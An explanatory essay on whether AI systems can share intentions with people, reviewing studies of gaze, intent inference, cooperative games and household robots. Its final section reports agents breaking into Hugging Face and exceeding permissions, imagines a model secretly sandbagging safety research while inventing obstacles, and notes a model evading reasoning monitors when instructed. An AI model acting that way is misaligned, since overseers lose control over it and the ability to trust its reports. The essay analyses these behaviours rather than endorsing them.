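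Partners can share an intention even when only one of them chooses the goal. When a friend helps you move house, you decide where the table goes, and the friend can still intend that the two of you carry it there. The reward can also depend on who does the work. Some people enjoy building, and if θ includes that, an assistant that has inferred it should leave them some of the blocks. Its plan would then depend on their taking part. The assistant would aim for this only because they want to take part, but partners in a shared intention can have different reasons, like Bratman's politicians from rival parties who pass a law together. Such an assistant could meet much of Bratman's account if its plans were stable enough to count as intentions.

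The signal-reading robot comes closer to shared intention in another way. The person chooses a move because of how the robot will interpret it, and the robot interprets it as chosen for that reason. Their plans therefore refer to each other, as partners' plans do in Bratman's account. However, this concerns how they communicate, and the robot could communicate the same way while treating the person only as the source of its instructions.

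Commitment is harder to find in an assistance game. A machine with a joint persistent goal has to tell its partner if it concludes that the goal is impossible, whereas a machine in an assistance game will tell you only if this increases the expected reward. It usually will, because you would otherwise waste your time. But if the news came too late to change anything, the machine would have no reason to tell you, even though you might reasonably feel that it should have. Unlike the tray-carrying robot with a soft goal, the machine also has no goal of its own to give up for your sake, so the two of you have nothing to negotiate.

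Many people may want a machine to infer their goals. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. The models are supposed to serve what people value and to treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of it. This resembles an assistance game, in which the machine can't observe a person's goal directly and treats what the person says or does as evidence of it.

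But OpenAI also sets firm boundaries and requires human oversight, so a model should sometimes refuse to help with a goal it has correctly inferred. A game with one person and one machine includes other people's interests only if that person cares about them. If a user wants to read a colleague's private messages, a model that infers this goal perfectly still needs some other reason to refuse.

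## Tests of current AI systems as partners

Researchers seldom test whether an AI system shares an intention with someone, but they have tested many of the abilities this would require. A partner helping to carry a table, for example, has to notice what the other person is looking at, act on what that person wants, keep pace, and say so if it stops trying. A system can be good at one of these and bad at another, and the newest system isn't always the best.

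### Attending together

When someone carrying a table says "mind that", they are usually looking at the thing they mean. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, tested whether vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, can use this cue. They photographed a person sitting at a table and looking at one of two, three or four objects, and asked the models to pick the right object from a list. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

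| | Two objects | Three objects | Four objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94 | 88 | 76 |
| Gaze-LLE, a program specialised for gaze | 78 | 67 | 47 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 | 46 | 31 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 65 | 41 | 30 |
| Guessing | 50 | 33 | 25 |

(The people saw a different set of photographs, which was about equally hard.)

In some photographs, the person kept their head still and moved only their eyes. When there were more than two objects, GPT-5.2 more often chose the object the head was facing than the one the person was looking at, and its answers hardly depended on the eyes. Sharper pictures did not help. Zhang and colleagues think the most likely cause is the training data, in which heads and eyes probably point the same way most of the time. When they retrained Gaze-LLE on their own photographs, its accuracy in cases where head and eyes disagreed rose from 16% to 34%. This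 supports their explanation, although Gaze-LLE was still wrong in most of these cases.

Zhang and colleagues told the models to answer without reasoning first, which may have made them less accurate. Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues (2026), in *Eyes on VLM*, found that one model located gazes much more accurately when it reasoned step by step and had seen worked examples. With the same help, Gemini 3.1 Pro misjudged the direction of a gaze by 16.4 degrees on average and GPT-5.4 by 22.4, compared with 11.0 for a person. These tests used ordinary pictures, in which people mostly turn their heads towards what they are looking at. Gaze-LLE was nearly as accurate as a person on such pictures but got fewer than half of the four-object photographs right, so the newer models' scores may overstate how well they can read eyes.

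Wang and colleagues also asked models whether two people in a picture were attending to the same thing. Gemini's F1 score was 0.73 and GPT-5.4's was 0.72. These are not much higher than the 0.67 that a program would have scored by always answering yes, since half of the pairs were sharing attention. The test also measures only whether a model can recognise shared attention between other people, not whether it can attend jointly with a partner, as children learn to do at about 12 to 18 months.

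Misreading a gaze is a coordination failure, and making general-purpose models more capable has not reliably fixed it. GPT-5.2 did little better than a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training a model specifically on gaze works better. Wang and colleagues did this with a small model and cut its error from 29.9 degrees to 14.2, which made it more accurate than Gemini.

### Acting on inferred intent

Someone who tells a chatbot that they are proud of a birdhouse they have built probably wants congratulations, but the chatbot may respond with suggestions for improving it. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, asked whether models that do this have failed to work out what the sender wants, or have worked it out and failed to act on it. The study used 120 messages about 60 things that people had made:

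1. Both messages about the birdhouse ended with the same words, "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." What came before showed that the sender wanted either recognition or criticism.
2. Kwon recorded the model's internal activity just before it began to reply.
3. Using these recordings, Kwon trained a probe, in this case a simple classifier, to identify which of the two the sender wanted.
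4. The openings came in eight pairs of phrasings. Kwon trained the probe on seven pairs and tested it on the remaining one, so it could not succeed by recognising particular words.

A classifier that used only the words was right 48% of the time, no better than guessing, while the probe was right every time in all six models Kwon tested. In the smallest model, the probe was right 74% of the time at an early stage of processing and 100% of the time later on, which suggests that the model works out the sender's wish from the whole message. The probe was right 87–95% of the time when senders only hinted at what they wanted, for instance by mentioning that the object was a birthday present or was going into a portfolio. The words-only classifier was right 65% of the time on these messages.

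Yet three of the six models respected a wish for recognition only 57–65% of the time and gave unrequested feedback the rest of the time. The other three respected it 82–93% of the time.

A probe can find information that a model never uses, so the probe's accuracy doesn't show that the information could have affected the reply. Kwon therefore altered the smallest model's internal activity as it wrote, pushing it in a direction associated with wanting recognition. The share of replies that respected the sender's wish rose from 65% to 98%. Three people rated a sample of the replies without knowing which ones Kwon had altered, and they found a similar improvement. This is good evidence that such a state can guide what the model writes. But Kwon had to search for a direction that worked, and found it at a later stage of processing than the one where the probe did best, so the state Kwon altered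 may not be quite the same as the one the probe detected. At full strength, the change could also make the model ignore an explicit request for criticism.

This failure concerns intention more than coordination. The models had the information they needed to adjust to the sender but did not reliably act on it. Bratman's conditions require each partner to plan around the other's intentions, not just recognize them.

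The gap seems to narrow in larger models, though not steadily. All three models that often failed had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but another model with 7 billion respected the wish 88% of the time, compared with 82% for one with 14 billion and 78% for one with 32 billion. Outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment on the leading closed models, because it requires access to the models' internal activity.

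In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) use a method that needs only a model's answers. They reworded requests by translating them through several languages and back into English, then measured how much of the variation in the answers came from intent, wording and chance. Suppose people ask how much to budget for various trips. If 70% of the variation in the answers comes from differences in what they want to know, 20% from wording and 10% from chance, the model is following their intent fairly well. Across the five Llama and Gemma models they tested, intent usually accounted for a larger share of the variation in the larger models' answers, but the gains were uneven and often modest.

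This method measures consistency, not correctness. A model that always criticised people who wanted praise and praised people who wanted criticism would get a perfect score. The two methods therefore work best together, since Kwon's checks whether the reply is the right kind.

### Keeping pace

Many researchers test cooperation with Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen and score points by delivering soup. Programs that learn by playing with copies of themselves often do badly with people, because they learn habits that people don't share, such as always walking clockwise round the counter. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, tried to prevent this by varying both the kitchens and the partners. They trained several programs in thousands of randomly generated kitchens and kept half-trained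 versions of each, so that the partners would differ in skill. Then they trained a new program to play with all of them and to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later, which requires some idea of what the partner will do.

Seventy-three people played with this program and with five earlier ones. They scored more points with the new program, found it less frustrating and thought it adapted to them better. It had not trained in the test kitchens, while four of the five earlier programs had. The program adjusted to its partner's skill. In one situation, it put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was good, but walked to the other pot if its partner was a beginner, to make sure they finished at least one soup. But the researchers note that it represents a partner's general skill and not what that particular partner is about to do.

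A team can also score well when the person contributes little. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports two studies using the cooking game Overcooked, one with pairs of people and one in which each person played with a program. The pairs of people got better from game to game as they worked out a strategy together. Although people in the mixed pairs gradually took over more of the deliveries, the scores hardly changed, because the program could do most of the work by itself. Such a program is useful, but the score would not change much without its human partner.

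Household tasks are harder because the partners can't see the whole house. *PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of 100,000 such tasks in simulated homes, for example clearing the plates from a dining table and washing them. When a person worked with a language model of that time, the pair took about 1.5 times as many steps as two people and 1.1 times as many as one person working alone. People could solve 93% of the tasks, while the models solved 30% when they had to rely on realistic vision and movement skills.

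In *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) tested four newer language models on 1,000 of these tasks. Each model controlled both a robot and a simulated human, who could not send each other messages. The researchers varied what the robot and the human knew about each other. The table shows the results for DeepSeek V3.2, the most successful of the four models.

| What the partners had | Tasks completed | Simulation steps | Unnecessary moves |
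|---|---|---|---|
| Only their own view of objects | 82.3% | 3,857 | 38.2% |
| Sight of what the other was doing, when in the same room | 83.6% | 3,112 | 28.1% |
| Exchange of knowledge about objects, when in the same room | 82.2% | 2,951 | 34.8% |
| Both | 82.4% | 2,794 | 27.5% |
| Only their own view, plus instructions to predict the other's next action | 75.2% | 5,486 | 35.0% |
| Both, plus instructions to predict | 80.0% | 3,551 | 27.0% |

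These success rates are much higher than the 30% in 2024, but much of the difference comes from the test. The simulator gave the robot perfect information about whatever was in view and carried out its movements without error. The study also had no human pairs for comparison, so it doesn't show whether people still need more steps with a model than with another person, as they did in 2024.

All four models wasted less effort when they could see what their partner was doing. But asking them to predict the partner's next action lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that agents left jobs undone because they expected the partner to do them. Accuracy in predicting the type of action fell by more than a third when the researchers stopped giving credit for naming something the partner was already doing.

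People can leave jobs to each other because they usually have more to go on than a prediction of what the other will do. If your partner says "I'll get the cups", you can leave the cups to them, and complain if they forget. The agents in this study could not say anything like this. Their mistakes were failures of coordination, but a commitment would have prevented some of them.

The robot also tended to finish first and leave the simulated human working alone. This was partly because only the human could clean, fill or switch things on, and those jobs often have to wait until someone moves the object. But a robot that counts only its own completed jobs may also have no reason to check whether its partner is still busy.

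Controlling a robot arm beside a moving person is harder still. *HRIBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three systems that turn camera images into arm movements, each with simulated people. The best system succeeded in 53% of tasks where the person showed or pointed out what to do, and in 50% of joint tasks, such as handing something over. When the person got in the way or changed the scene, all three succeeded only 10% of the time. They still performed the steps in the right order, so they seem to have carried on with the plan when they should have yielded or adapted. These figures are rough because each task had only ten test runs.

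Poor physical skill limits robots even when they work alone. *PAIR* (2026) gave two systems of this kind household tasks to do alone, and neither completed any of them, mostly because they could not reliably pick up and place objects or open doors. Both systems had little training data, but a robot that can't handle objects reliably will be a poor partner even if it can cooperate.

AI systems do much better on narrow tasks with real people. In *Learning to Plan in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), 12 adults worked with a robot to find coloured cups and balls hidden in a drawer, a cabinet or a shelf. They succeeded in 96% of 75 trials, after about six turns on average. So newer systems are closing the coordination gap in games and in small, well-defined tasks, but there is much less evidence of this in ordinary homes.

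### Keeping common ground

Two partners can misunderstand each other even when they use the same words. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks an AI system to make a poster more visually appealing for a five-year-old. The person wants bold shapes and very little text, but the system produces bright colours and cartoons, which is also a sensible interpretation. A human designer might ask which was meant or show two sketches, whereas an AI system usually doesn't show how it has interpreted the request, so the user has to work out what went wrong from the finished poster. If the user then complains that the poster is "too childish", the system may change the colours when the problem was the cartoons.

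In Bratman's terms, the partners' subplans don't mesh, like those of the two people who want to paint the house different colours. This is a failure to coordinate plans, and nobody notices it until one partner has done the work.

Such mistakes seem to accumulate in long conversations. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) cites several recent studies in which AI agents drifted from the user's original objective over many messages, and others in which users had to keep explaining what they wanted. It also cites research showing that people give AI systems more detailed instructions than they give human colleagues, because they expect the systems to have worse judgement. People therefore do some of the work of keeping common ground before the conversation starts.

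Models may guess instead of asking partly because of how developers train them. Suppose a request has two plausible meanings, and the model gives the more likely one a probability of 60%. Answering straight away will satisfy the user 60% of the time, while asking first will satisfy nearly everyone, but one message later. Training that scores each message separately will favour guessing, because a clarifying question doesn't fulfil the request. Molinaro and colleagues describe a method, CollabLLM, that instead estimates the value of a reply over a whole simulated conversation. This encourages models to clarify what the user means and can improve their performance, and Laidlaw and colleagues hope that assistance games will do the same.

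Asking is not always right, however. Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026), in *How Systems Treat Intent*, distinguish three reasons why a request may leave a detail open:

1. The user doesn't mind how the system settles it.
2. The user has an answer in mind but hasn't mentioned it.
3. The user doesn't know yet, but will accept some options and reject others when they see them.

A robot that asks a question whenever it is uncertain isn't always helpful. If you ask it to put the table in the living room and don't mind where, a question would be an annoying waste of time. If you want the table by the window, the robot should ask. If you won't know where you want it until you see it in place, asking wouldn't help much, and the robot would do better to try a few positions.

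A system also has to use the answers it gets. *HAS-Bench* (2026) compared how well AI agents did the same tasks with and without a person taking part. The person's participation helped most capable agents, especially in programming and research, where the person could supply missing information or feedback. Some agents did not benefit because they could not make good use of what the person told them. More capable models therefore seem to have an advantage, and training like CollabLLM's should help. But Molinaro and colleagues cite studies of drifting agents from 2025 and 2026, so the problem is far from solved.

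### Telling a wish from a decision

In Bratman's terms, "It might be nice to have the table by the window" expresses a desire, while "I've decided to put the table by the window" expresses an intention. Both describe the same arrangement, but a good helper would respond differently to each, perhaps by discussing the first and picking up one end of the table for the second.

Ram and colleagues examined systems described in 198 papers from eleven conferences and journals on human-computer interaction. They found that these systems almost never distinguish users' tentative preferences from their settled intentions, and usually do not represent what users want in a form that users can inspect, correct and reuse.

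The systems' designers may have overlooked this because they were trying to find out *what* the user wants, and even a perfect answer to that question leaves out how settled the user is. Assistance games have the same gap, because the goal θ records which outcomes a person prefers but not whether they have decided to pursue one. The agent that agreed to pay for Sebastian Heyneman's sponsorship at Davos arguably made this kind of mistake, since he had asked it to look for a way in but had not decided to pay for one.

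Ram and colleagues call this property of a user's intent its "degree of commitment", but it belongs under intention because it concerns only whether the user has made up their mind.

The review covers research systems, so it may be a poor guide to what language models can do. A good model can presumably tell "might" from "have decided" when the user chooses their words carefully. Keeping track of the difference over weeks of work is harder, because an idea may stay in the system's records long after the user has dropped it. Molinaro and colleagues propose a lasting record of users' goals that would separate those the user has endorsed from those the system has only inferred. This would help, though a user can also endorse a goal provisionally. The record is still a proposal, and the review contains no evidence that newer systems are improving.

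Partners also need ways to settle who will do what. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) describes a robot that shared household tasks with 18 people across a coffee table. It could ask the person to do a step, propose splitting a step, say that it couldn't do something, and accept or refuse the person's requests. People make commitments to each other in similar ways. When the robot accepts a request, it mainly means that it will now attempt the step, but even that lets the person plan more reliably than guessing would.

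### Staying in the task

A partner can depart from a joint task by doing less than the two agreed or by doing more. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents went beyond their task when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then built an evaluation to check whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permissions. In this evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for public use, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did.

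Doing less than agreed is harder to notice, because a partner can hide it. Suppose safety researchers ask a model to help train another model to evade monitoring, so that they can learn to catch models that do this. Out of context, the request looks harmful, and the model might have doubts about it.

If the model openly refused, the researchers could explain their purpose, change the task or do it themselves. If it quietly did bad work instead, they might conclude that their idea didn't work and drop a useful line of research.

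A model that did this would behave much like José, who sets off for the bank with Marta but secretly means to cut the walk short. If the model took on the task and then stopped aiming at it, that would be a failure of intention. It would also look from the outside like a failure of commitment, because the researchers would still be relying on the model, and it would not have told them it had given up or asked them to release it.

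If the model also made up obstacles to explain its poor results, that might suggest it had intentions of its own, since a system with no aims would have no reason to hide anything. But training could also produce a habit of half-hearted work and plausible excuses on certain topics, without any plan behind it. Researchers could distinguish a plan from a habit by blocking one way of avoiding the work and seeing whether the model finds another.

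OpenAI's evaluation measures whether a model does too much, so Astra's good result doesn't show that newer models are less likely to do too little. Monitoring may not reveal when a model does too little, either. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model breaks security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that it could evade monitors that read its written reasoning, at least when instructed to try. Researchers could test for the problem by giving a model the same task under two descriptions, only one of which is likely to raise doubts, and comparing the results, but a user who gives the model a task only once can't make that comparison.
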